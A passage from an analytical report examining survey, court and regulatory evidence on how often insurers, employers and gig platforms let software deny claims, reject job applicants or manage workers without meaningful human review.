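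As in the earlier example of 100 loan applications, that design can push the automated share of approvals towards 100% while the automated share of denials stays at zero. A growing proportion of the requests clinicians see are then ones they are likely to refuse. Whether this improves their decisions depends on whether the insurer gives them the time automation saves.

### Companies are not claims

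These counts don't measure the share of decisions made without human review, because an insurer that is only looking into vendors' products counts the same toward the 52 as one whose software approves nine in ten requests.

The count of firms is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the health survey, NAIC asked companies about their progress with AI in each part of the business, and only 18 said they had it in production for prior authorization, fewer than the 29 that reported using it for approvals in individual plans alone. Several written answers also match word for word, which suggests that companies in the same group copied them. If so, the 93 insurers represent fewer than 93 separate decisions about how to use AI.

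NAIC came closer to measuring the automated share when it asked each company what percentage of its AI algorithms ran with no human intervention, what percentage suggested an answer to a person and what percentage only supplied information. Of 84 companies, 54 entered 0% for algorithms with no human intervention, 21 entered 5% and two entered 75%. The simple average is about 3%.

The 3% is a share of algorithms, and some algorithms make far more decisions than others, so it doesn't show what share of their decisions insurers automate. The question also left out generalized linear models, and at least some of the zeros come from companies that don't use AI for decisions at all. One insurer reasonably complained in its answer that the question was badly worded, asking, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

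The NAIC has since been developing a tool that examiners can use to gather details of an insurer's AI systems. Twelve states were piloting it in March 2026, and adoption was expected at the association's autumn meeting. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the pilot has grown in scope. Cole and colleagues instead propose a regular supplement to insurers' annual statements, which would record whether a company uses AI, in which functions, under what written policy and with whose data. This would at least produce data over time, but the data would describe companies rather than individual decisions. The supplement would be far more useful if it also recorded how many denials each insurer issued and how many of those a person examined first.

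### Cigna's batches

The dispute over automated denials began with a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The news organization ProPublica described it in March 2023. The software compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary, and put the claims that didn't match into batches. A company doctor signed off on every denial, but did so a batch at a time, usually without opening any patient's file.

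ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per file, the same refusals would have taken about 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 75 doctors over those two months.

An average of 1.2 seconds per case leaves little room for a doctor to have studied more than a few files. A count based on Cigna's records would put the automated share of refusals at zero because every case was nominally reviewed, but almost none received an effective review, so the true share was close to 100%.

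Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not involve AI and sped up payment for common, fairly low-cost tests. It added that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. Cigna's description of the tool is probably right, but it makes little difference to the patient. Claims systems had been automatically refusing claims over this kind of mismatch between two codes for years. PxDx was controversial because Cigna presented the refusals as medical judgements by a doctor. The claim that nobody went without care is true only in a narrow sense, because patients who had already had the test could be left with the bill.

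Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). According to Cole and colleagues, they alleged that Cigna used an algorithm to reject claims without physician review. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead.

### The nH Predict suits

The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana involve a different kind of pressure on the human reviewer. Both companies sell Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older Americans. Both used nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

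Families of UnitedHealth members filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the insurer relied on an AI program's estimates to cut off payment while patients' own doctors still thought they needed care. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reports that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states. The health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted.

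UnitedHealth answered that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It described the program as a guide that helps staff and families plan for the care a patient may need, and said that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if this is accurate, the plaintiffs could have a strong case, because a case manager who has to stay within 1% of a prediction, or about five hours on a 20-day stay, has no real authority to disagree with it. Effective review requires both time and the authority to change the outcome, and Cigna's doctors had only the authority. If STAT's report is right, UnitedHealth's staff had enough time but could not depart meaningfully from the prediction.

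Online posts about the case often say the program has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, found this claim circulating again as news in September 2026. In the complaint, 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say about 0.2% of denied patients appeal. By the formula used earlier for platforms' appeals, successful appeals prove errors in about 0.18% of all denials. The overall error rate could be between that figure and almost 100%, depending on how many of the patients who never appealed were wrongly refused. Frail people in nursing homes would find it hard to fight an insurer, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence that the other denials were correct.

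In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the breach of contract claims continue. Potter reports that the company has since had to hand over internal information in the case. Internal records of predicted and actual stays would show how often employees departed from the program's predictions. If they almost never did, the program was in practice making the decisions, much as the European court found for SCHUFA's credit scores.

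Humana members filed a similar suit in Kentucky in December 2023, and a judge allowed part of it to proceed in August 2025. Humana said that it keeps a "human in the loop" whenever it uses AI, and that only physician medical directors make adverse coverage decisions. At Cigna, too, only physicians refused claims.

### Laws that require a clinician

State legislatures have responded mainly by specifying who must make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, Senate Bill 1120, took effect in January 2025. Cole and colleagues explain that it requires a licensed physician or a qualified health professional with relevant expertise to review any case in which the insurer denies, delays or modifies care on grounds of medical necessity. The law also bars insurers from basing such a decision only on data about groups of patients, which is essentially what critics accuse nH Predict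 of doing.

Other states word the rule differently. A 2025 Texas law prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation.

All three laws let insurers automate approvals, which seems sensible because patients rarely object to fast approval. They also don't cover most of the refusals that claims systems have always issued. An insurer's software can reject a claim without a clinician's review if the patient's cover had lapsed or the clinic billed twice, because neither reason involves a judgement about medical necessity. The automated share of *all* refusals could therefore stay high in a state that prohibits automated medical refusals.

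It is less clear whether these laws preserve review or only the doctor's signature, and Cigna's history is discouraging. Many states already required a doctor to make medical refusals when Cigna built PxDx, and Cigna met that requirement by having doctors sign refusals in batches. A law that requires a doctor to decide, without addressing how long the doctor spends or whether the doctor reads the file, gives an insurer a reason to employ doctors but much less reason to let them disagree. Arizona's requirement of individual review would at least make batch signing hard to defend. Texas's ban looks stricter still, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as making a decision in part. An insurer could argue that a program that picks out doubtful cases and summarizes the records only prepares the decision.

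Laws that bar software from denying requests also make the surveys harder to interpret, because they give insurers a reason to describe a system that recommends denial as support for a clinician. Some of the companies that told the NAIC they had no interest in AI for denials may well have systems that flag the requests a doctor then refuses.

Regulators could check whether human review is meaningful by looking at what reviewers change. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, an account of NAIC's summer 2026 meeting, argues that a company should be able to show where review altered an outcome, and that review which always ends in approval may be only "a procedural click". The share of recommended denials that clinicians overturn would be simple to collect, but a low share could mean either that clinicians approve recommendations without scrutiny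 or that the system is nearly always right. Planting a few wrong recommendations in the queue, as researchers do in experiments on rubber-stamping, would show which explanation is right.

Time per decision is the other obvious check, and some of the data already exist. One insurer told NAIC that its monitoring can include tools that time decisions, to detect staff who rely too heavily on the AI's suggestions. ProPublica needed leaked records to find the 1.2-second figure for Cigna, but a state examiner could ask for an insurer's timing logs.

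## Surveys, inspections and lawsuits on automatic rejection of job applicants

Nobody counts rejected job applications the way the EU counts restricted online posts or American regulators count refused mortgages. Published figures on automatic rejection range from 6% to 75%, and most come from companies that sell to job seekers or recruiters. A British regulator's inquiry and a California lawsuit have produced better evidence, but not a percentage.

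### From application to rejection

An *applicant tracking system* is software that employers use to receive, sort and filter job applications. Workday, Greenhouse and iCIMS sell such systems. Employers use them largely because they receive so many applications. One recruiter quoted in Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?* expected a data analyst opening to draw 400 or 500 résumés within a week.

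The system first stores each applicant's form and résumé. It then *parses* the résumé, which means extracting job titles, employers, qualifications and skills into separate fields. The original file stays available, but according to Mirrai Careers, a careers website, a recruiter who searches those fields won't find an applicant whose skills the software misread.

Applicants next answer *knockout questions*, which are yes-or-no checks on requirements such as the right to work in the country or a particular licence. Many systems also score how well the résumé fits the job advertisement. Workday's Candidate Skills Match, for example, grades applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". College Recruiter's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* explains that recruiters often see the highest-ranked applicants first by default. Finally, a recruiter or the system marks each unsuccessful application as rejected,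 and the applicant is sent an email.

An applicant can be rejected at three of these steps without anyone reading her application. If she fails a knockout question, the employer's settings determine whether the system rejects her at once or passes her to a person. An employer can also set a threshold, such as a 75% match or seven of ten required skills, and have the system reject everyone below it. Or she may rank 180th, and the recruiter opens only the top 20 files, fills the job and sends everyone else the same rejection in one batch.

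The system's log would record the knockout and threshold rejections as automatic, but the batch rejection as the recruiter's decision, much as a bank's log lists the clerk who clicks "confirm" as the decision-maker. All three meet the definition of a fully automated decision because no person examined the applicant.

About half of the recruiters Enhancv interviewed said applying early improves a candidate's chances because recruiters read applications in order of arrival. If they stop once they have a shortlist, later applications go unread even though no software has judged them. The share of applications nobody reads can therefore be much larger than the share software rejects.

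### The 75% claim

Job seekers often hear that software rejects 75% of résumés before a human sees them. Mirrai Careers traces the figure to a 2012 sales pitch by Preptel, a résumé optimization company that went bankrupt the following year without publishing how it arrived at the figure. By this account, Forbes repeated the figure in 2014, CIO.com cited Forbes, and CNBC cited CIO.com. The claim still circulates. VisualCV's *Resume Statistics and 2026 Hiring Trends* (2026) states that about 25 in every 100 applications reach a human reviewer.

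None of the surveys below supports the claim that software rejects 75% of résumés, though it is more plausible that 75% go unread. One of Enhancv's recruiters said that a single question about residence and visa sponsorship eliminates about 30% of applicants for her technical roles. Another said that if the first 300 or so résumés include strong candidates, interviews probably start before anyone looks at the rest.

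If both things happened with a vacancy that drew 1,000 applications, the visa question would remove 300 and the recruiter would open 300 of the remaining 700, leaving 400 unopened. In total, 70% of applications would go unread, although software would have rejected only 30%. In College Recruiter's example, an even larger share goes unread, because recruiters open only the top 10 or 20 of 100 applications.

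These examples are of vacancies that draw many applicants. Enhancv's recruiters said that specialized and senior jobs usually draw fewer than 200, and that they vet those applicants more closely. So 75% may be about right for some openings, but there is no evidence that it is the average, and Preptel can't have known what the average was.

### Why the surveys disagree

Enhancv interviewed 25 American recruiters in September and October 2025. Of these, 23 (the widely quoted 92%) said their systems do not automatically reject résumés for formatting, content or design. The other two had set thresholds for automatic rejection.

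The 92% figure excludes knockout questions, which 84% of the same recruiters said they rely on. A recruiter whose visa question removes 30% of applicants without human review could be among the 92%. Enhancv discloses this exclusion, but its headline message that people rather than software reject résumés is much broader than its finding.

The sample is also very small. Enhancv gives a margin of plus or minus six points for its 8% figure, but an exact 90% interval for two recruiters out of 25 runs from about 1% to 23%, even if the 25 were a random sample. The count is also slightly uncertain, because Enhancv says the two recruiters with automatic rejection use Bullhorn and BambooHR, then mentions another who automatically rejects low scorers in Phenom, which would make three.

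Repeated coverage has made the study look more substantial than it is. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025) covered it that November, and Stojan wrote about it for Rolling Stone UK in an article produced in partnership with Enhancv. In August 2026, Enhancv's *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026) reported the same percentages from 25 recruiters. It apparently used the same interviews, so it is not a second measurement.

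Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026) covers 1,000 American hiring managers, recruited through the polling company Pollfish. Their answers range widely depending on the wording:

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Genius | 1,000 US hiring managers | AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review | 6% |
| Enhancv | 25 US recruiters | The system rejects on content, knockout questions aside | 8% |
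| Resume Genius | The same 1,000 | AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans | 19% |
| Resume Genius | The same 1,000 | The tracking system screens out applications on criteria managers set | 37% |
| Zinc | 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals | They "automate rejections entirely" | 37% |
| Enhancv | The same 25 | They rely on knockout questions | 84% |

Resume Genius got 6%, 19% and 37% from the same managers, so differences between samples can't explain the spread. Few managers chose "limited human review", which sounds like an admission of carelessness. Screening on "criteria they set" sounds like ordinary management and would include a question about work permits.

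The 37% is probably also a share of only the managers whose company has a tracking system, which would make it about 26% of all managers. Another 49% said they personally review résumés and use the system to flag, rank or organize them. The two answers add up to 86%, but only 71% of managers said their company has a tracking system, so these can't be shares of all managers unless managers could pick both answers. The 26% is close to the 25% who said AI can screen out or reject candidates (19% plus 6%), but the two questions concern different tools and the match may be a coincidence.

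Like the counts of insurers, both versions are shares of respondents, so they include managers whose systems reject very few applicants.

Later accounts omit these qualifications. Resume Genius (2026) restated its 37% as the share of managers who say candidates are screened out before an employer sees them, and Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems* described the applications as "fully screened out". HR Gazette's *What 25 Recruiters Reveal About Resume Screening* misreported Enhancv's figure of 92% of recruiters as 92% of rejections.

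The British 37% comes from a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks. *AI reshapes UK recruitment, sparking concerns over empathy loss* (Knowles, 2025) reported the survey in October 2025. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*, 62% of respondents use AI to screen candidates, and 47% use it to move them through the hiring process. The phrase "automate rejections entirely" could mean that software decides whom to reject, or that a recruiter decides and software sends the email, which most tracking systems can do. The coverage doesn't give the survey question, so we can't tell how many respondents meant each. In Zinc's *How to Lose a Candidate in 10 Days*, a talent acquisition director at Mastercard says that most firms won't let AI finalize a decision, which is some evidence against the first meaning.

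The companies' commercial interests differ. Preptel had an obvious reason to present software as the obstacle, since it sold a way around it. Enhancv and Resume Genius both sell résumé builders, so they benefit if applicants worry about their résumés, but Enhancv markets its templates as appealing to human readers as well as software. These interests don't make the survey answers false, but they may have influenced which answers became headlines.

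Surveys of applicants can't establish the share of applications rejected without human review, because applicants can't see whether a person reviewed theirs. The Independent's *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* (2026) reports that 53% of job seekers in research by the job site CV-Library believed AI had rejected them without a human reviewing their application. IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) reports that 27% of recruiters think strong applications get filtered out before interview.

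The worry that automatic screening rejects qualified applicants is older than the current AI tools. *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller, Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed more than 2,000 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of these employers, 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. The usual cause was a simple filter, such as one that excludes anyone with a long gap in employment. The 88% is the share of employers who think this happens to some candidates. It doesn't measure how many candidates are screened out, although people quote it as a rejection rate.

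### The Information Commissioner's inquiry

All these surveys rely on employers to describe their own practice correctly, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has found that they often don't. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026.

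Most of these employers believed their tools only supported decisions. Typically, the recruiter chose how much weight to give traits such as adaptability, and the tool gave each candidate a "fit" score based on written answers or skills tests. Hiring managers then had to look at the scores on a dashboard and manually select people for the next stage, which the employers considered the human involvement.

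The ICO disagreed. Employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In some cases they approved the low scores without considering them, and in others they didn't intervene. The regulator concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards for candidates than the law requires.

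The manager in the ICO's example, described earlier, was trained to review all the scores but only glances at the candidates marked red. Some of those marked amber may be reviewed properly.

In a hypothetical pool of 200 candidates, 40 are rated green, 60 amber and 100 red. The manager reads all the green applications and half the amber ones, then invites ten green candidates to interview. Of the 190 rejected candidates, the manager has read the applications of 60 (30 green and 30 amber) but not those of the other 130. This means 68% of the rejections were automated, but none of the invitations were. Yet the employer's records would show that a manager made all 200 decisions, and the employer could honestly tick "humans make all final hiring decisions" in a survey, as 32% of managers in Resume Genius's survey did.

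The ICO gives no figure of its own for the share of employers that reject applicants automatically, or for the share of rejections made that way. It describes the work as voluntary engagement rather than an audit, and qualifies its main finding with the word "likely". Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident than most that they follow the law, so practice elsewhere could be worse. But the ICO looked specifically at employers that use automation in recruitment, and many small firms still read every application because they receive only about a dozen.

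The ICO cites Zinc's 37% to support its conclusion, but its own evidence is stronger because it compared what employers believed about their process with what managers seemed to be doing. A survey records only what employers believe. If most employers in the inquiry misjudged their own process, the survey answers in the table probably understate automatic rejection too, at least where managers said that people review everything.

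### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software. He says every one turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, arguing that its AI screening puts applicants at a disadvantage because of their race, age or disability. Other applicants have since joined, and the case now includes claims of sex discrimination.

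One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. A recruiter seems very unlikely to have read the application. But the timing doesn't show that AI had scored it, because a failed knockout question would trigger the same email.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) records Workday's statement that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period at issue, which began in September 2020. Workday was arguing that the case would be unmanageably large. The figure covers rejections by any method, including those by recruiters who had interviewed the candidate and those by employers that never switched on the AI features. It counts applications rather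 than applicants, so Mobley alone accounts for more than 100.

A total that size probably doesn't prove that software did most of the rejecting. At 30 seconds each, people could have looked at all 1.1 billion applications in about nine million hours. That is the full-time work of roughly 1,100 recruiters over four and a half years, a small number across the thousands of organizations that use Workday. Calculating the share rejected without human review would also require the number of applications nobody opened, which is not in the record.

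The two sides also dispute what the software can do. Workday says its AI doesn't recommend candidates or screen them out, and that customers can turn its features on or off, or ignore them. The plaintiffs point to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In recruiting, to *disposition* an applicant means to give the application its final status, often a rejection.

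In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. The group includes applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if that result went to the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Someone graded "low" could qualify even if a recruiter then read the whole file. Applicants sorted only by the employer's own criteria don't qualify, because the software would then be no different from a spreadsheet.

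That definition suits a discrimination case, since a biased score can hurt an applicant whether or not a person reads the file afterwards. But it is a poor measure of human review, because it includes some applicants whom recruiters considered carefully and leaves out those who failed a simple knockout question that nobody checked. So even a complete list of the group's members wouldn't show what share of rejections were automated.

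Workday has lost most of its legal arguments since then. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants in this kind of claim. In June she allowed claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, a commentary by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, says she accepted, at this early stage, that Workday could have played a material part in hiring decisions through its software. Her reasoning resembles the European court's in the SCHUFA case, where producing the credit score could itself be the decision.

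In the latest ruling, on 6 July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age discrimination point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the people who joined. It may be right about some of them, but applicants have no way of finding out whether they were scored, and the plaintiffs were still having to argue about who had been after more than three years of litigation.

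### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to get information from employers by law instead. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

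The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. A reader could also work out from the same summary that the tool failed to advance 1,160 of 1,800 applicants, or 64%. The auditor does not have to establish whether a recruiter opened any of those applicants' files.

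When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. About half of all applicants score above the median by definition, so these audits don't even give an upper limit on rejections.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have been breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human conclusions. An employer that thinks its managers make the final decision can therefore decide that it has nothing to audit, though the ICO's findings suggest that many employers would be wrong about this.

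### The missing series and the logs that could supply it

No true time series of automatic rejections exists for hiring. The closest source is Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,500 American hiring managers. It found that 58% used AI to screen résumés and applications, up from 35% in 2025.

Resume Genius calls the comparison "directional" because some of its questions changed between surveys. The 35% baseline also looks uncertain. The *Hiring Insights Report* gives the same figure for AI that screens *or ranks* applications, and it puts the use of AI anywhere in hiring at 79%, while the later report gives 82% for 2025.

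Still, the 23-point rise very likely reflects a real spread of AI screening. Younger managers use it more, so a younger sample would raise the figure. But in 2026 the rate was 45% among baby boomers and 68% among Generation Z, so age alone could explain the whole rise only if the sample had gone from all baby boomers to all Generation Z. The rise does not measure how many more applicants AI rejects without human review, because the 58% includes any manager who uses AI to rank applications and then reads them all.

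Interview rates also suggest indirectly that human attention per applicant has fallen. VisualCV, drawing on two different sources, reports that about one applicant in seven got an interview in 2016 and one in 33 in 2024. If employers interviewed the same number of people per vacancy in both years, applications per vacancy rose nearly fivefold, and so did the time recruiters would have needed to read them all. Two figures from different sources are weak evidence of a trend, but the direction agrees with what Enhancv's recruiters describe.

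Employers' own systems could settle the question. A tracking system can hold the time each application arrived, its answers to knockout questions, its score, and when its status changed. If it also records when a user opens the file, an employer can count the rejections that no opening preceded:

| Rejected applications in a year (invented figures) | Number |
|---|---|
| Failed a knockout question, rejected by the system | 2,500 |
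| Scored below a threshold, rejected by the system | 500 |
| Never opened, rejected by a recruiter in a batch | 3,000 |
| Opened by a recruiter, then rejected | 4,000 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The automated share would be 30% according to the system's labels, but no one looked at 60% of these applicants. If applications doubled the next year and recruiters still had time to open only 4,000 of the files they rejected, the unread share would rise to 80% without any change to the software, so a survey about AI use would not detect the increase.

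This method would overstate effective review, because a recruiter can open a file without considering it. It could also miss some review, if the recruiter's list shows enough of each résumé to judge it without opening the file. Measuring how long each file stays open would help with the first problem, but a recruiter may leave a file open without reading it.

The logs are harder to obtain than to analyse. In the 2025 order, Judge Lin noted that Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can identify the grade an applicant received. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday does not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that when the plaintiffs demanded the data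 from employers, some had told them to ask Workday. The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias tests confidential as legal advice.

The data therefore belongs to thousands of employers. American employers already have to keep application records, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises them to preserve related data as well as the forms, and to negotiate access to their own scoring data before signing with a vendor. To track automatic rejection over time, a regulator could ask a fixed panel of large employers each year for their total rejections and their rejections of applications that no one had opened, both broken down by type of job. These figures would not reveal anything about individual applicants.

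## Surveys of algorithmic management at work and on gig platforms

Researchers use the term *algorithmic management* for software that sets workers' shifts, assigns their tasks or rates their work. On some gig platforms, the software may also suspend the accounts through which workers earn a living. Employers rarely publish counts of these decisions, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of managers and workers. Survey estimates of algorithmic management in Europe range from 7% of workplaces to 79% of firms, depending on the question asked.

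### From the rota to the closed account

Suppose a supermarket's software forecasts hourly customer numbers and drafts next week's rota. The store manager moves two people who can't work on Saturday, then publishes the rota, and cashiers see their shifts in an app. In another branch, the software publishes the rota itself. Scheduling is fully automated only in the second branch, but cashiers in both get the same notification.

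Software can also calculate bonuses, rank staff on a leaderboard or warn someone who misses a target. Suspensions and dismissals are much rarer but matter far more to the worker. If a delivery platform's software sends couriers a million job offers a week and its employees review all 200 account closures, 99.98% of these decisions are still automated. A single figure for algorithmic management would therefore mostly measure how platforms and employers assign work.

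### What managers report

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), published by the OECD, reports the broadest survey of managers. It covers more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. Mid-level managers said whether their firm used software for any of 15 purposes related to instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

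The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of American firms had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Over three quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools in the survey. In Europe, 69% of firms had a tool that instructs workers and 35% had one that evaluates them. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance.

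These figures count tools that only partly automate a manager's task, and even tools that collect data about workers without processing it. A firm whose only tool is an electronic time clock could therefore count as an adopter. The OECD acknowledges that this broad definition explains the high overall rates.

### What workers report

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) asked workers narrower questions. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Interviewers asked eight questions about algorithmic management, separate from those about monitoring. Among employees, 24% said a device automatically allocated their rosters or shift hours, 21% said one allocated their tasks, and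 only 5% said one set their speed of work.

The question closest to discipline, among the eight, was whether the employer could automatically cancel or suspend a worker's shifts for failing to keep up a minimum rating. Overall, 7% said yes, ranging from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain. The question was about what could happen, so the answers don't show how many workers lost a shift this way.

EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, surveyed 25,688 workers in the EU in spring 2025 (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025, *OSH Pulse 2025*). Of these, 27% said their organisation used digital technologies to "automatically allocate tasks or working time or shifts" to them.

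EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* covers 41,458 workplaces with at least five employees in 30 countries, surveyed between May and October 2024. The person who knew most about health and safety at each workplace answered the questions. In the EU, 7% of workplaces had systems that monitor workers' performance or behaviour.

In a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, 19% of employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one determined their working hours (*Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, 2026).

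| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers in four EU countries | The firm has at least one of 15 tools | 79% |
| OECD | The same managers | The firm has a tool that instructs workers | 69% |
| EU-OSHA | EU workers | Technology automatically allocates tasks, working time or shifts | 27% |
| JRC | EU employees | A device automatically allocates rosters or shift hours | 24% |
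| JRC | EU employees | A device automatically allocates tasks | 21% |
| Eurofound | EU employees | A program allocates tasks | 18% |
| Eurofound | EU employees | A program determines working hours | 10% |
| EU-OSHA | EU workplaces | Systems monitor performance or behaviour | 7% |

### Why managers and workers disagree

Managers report far more algorithmic management than workers do. In Italy, 64% of managers surveyed by the OECD said their firm had a tool that instructs workers. On the JRC's three closest questions, about working time, tasks and instructions, 20%, 15% and 8% of Italian employees said yes. Some employees may have said yes to more than one question, so at most 43% said yes to any of them. In France, the figures are 74% of managers and at most 49% of employees.

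Much of the gap probably arises because manager surveys count firms and worker surveys count people. If a firm of 200 people uses scheduling software only for its 40 warehouse staff, its manager would correctly report that the firm uses such a tool, even though 160 of its workers aren't subject to it and would say so. The sample matters too, because surveys of mid-level managers leave out firms too small to have any.

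In EU-OSHA's surveys the difference is reversed. Only 7% of workplaces reported monitoring systems, but 25% of workers said their employer used digital technology to supervise or monitor them. Both figures could be right if large workplaces do most of the monitoring. For example, if 93 workplaces with ten employees each monitored no one and seven with 45 each monitored everyone, 7% of workplaces would monitor about 25% of workers.

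The two worker surveys disagree about particular countries, and size can't explain why. In EU-OSHA's survey, the Netherlands had the highest share of workers whose tasks or working time were allocated automatically, at 37%, and Czechia had the lowest, at 11%. In the JRC's survey a few months earlier, the Netherlands was among the countries with the least algorithmic management, while 21% of Czech employees had their working time allocated automatically and 22% their tasks. Because EU-OSHA's question covers both practices, its Czech figure should be at least as high as either of the JRC's. EU-OSHA also interviewed the self-employed, but even if they made up a sixth of Czech workers and all answered no, the share among employees would be only about 13%. The translation of the questions or the order in which interviewers asked them may have led people to understand "automatically" differently.

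### Comparing the waves

Three of these surveys have an earlier wave or a forerunner, which gives three rough comparisons over time:

| Survey | Practice | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-OSHA, EU workers | Automatic allocation of tasks, working time or shifts | 30% (2022) | 27% (2025) |
| EU-OSHA, workplaces | Systems monitor performance | 10% (2019) | 7% (2024) |
| JRC, Germany | Automatic allocation of shifts or working time | over 10% (2021–22) | 23% (2024–25) |
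| JRC, Spain | Automatic allocation of shifts or working time | almost 20% (2021–22) | 32% (2024–25) |

In 2022, interviewers for EU-OSHA's worker survey asked about "digital devices such as a tablet, smartphone, computer, laptop, app or sensor", and in 2025 they asked about "digital technologies". The agency also added a separate item on automated instructions, and some people who would earlier have said yes to automatic allocation may have said yes to that item instead. Belli and De Keulenaer warn that these changes may affect comparisons between the two years.

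The results for single countries suggest that they did. Between 2022 and 2025, the share fell from 30% to 12% in Iceland, from 42% to 28% in Lithuania and from 31% to 18% in Hungary. Employers seldom abandon scheduling software, so falls that large in three years are hard to take at face value.

The workplace survey has a similar problem, because EU-OSHA updated its digital questions for 2024. The 2019 figure comes from an EU-OSHA information sheet, which also reports that 13% of enterprises used digital systems to set the pace of work. The 2024 list has no item on pace, and the one on monitoring now mentions behaviour as well as performance. A wider question would normally raise the share, so the drop in monitoring from 10% to 7% is odd, but it is too small to be strong evidence of a decline after a change of wording.

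The Joint Research Centre's earlier figures come from a pilot it ran in Spain and Germany between September 2021 and March 2022. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues kept the pilot's approach when they designed the larger survey, so this is probably the best of the comparisons. It suggests an increase of roughly 12 points in each country. Two measurements in two countries aren't enough to establish a European trend, and more automatic allocation doesn't necessarily mean that people review fewer decisions.

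### Whether a manager can overrule the software

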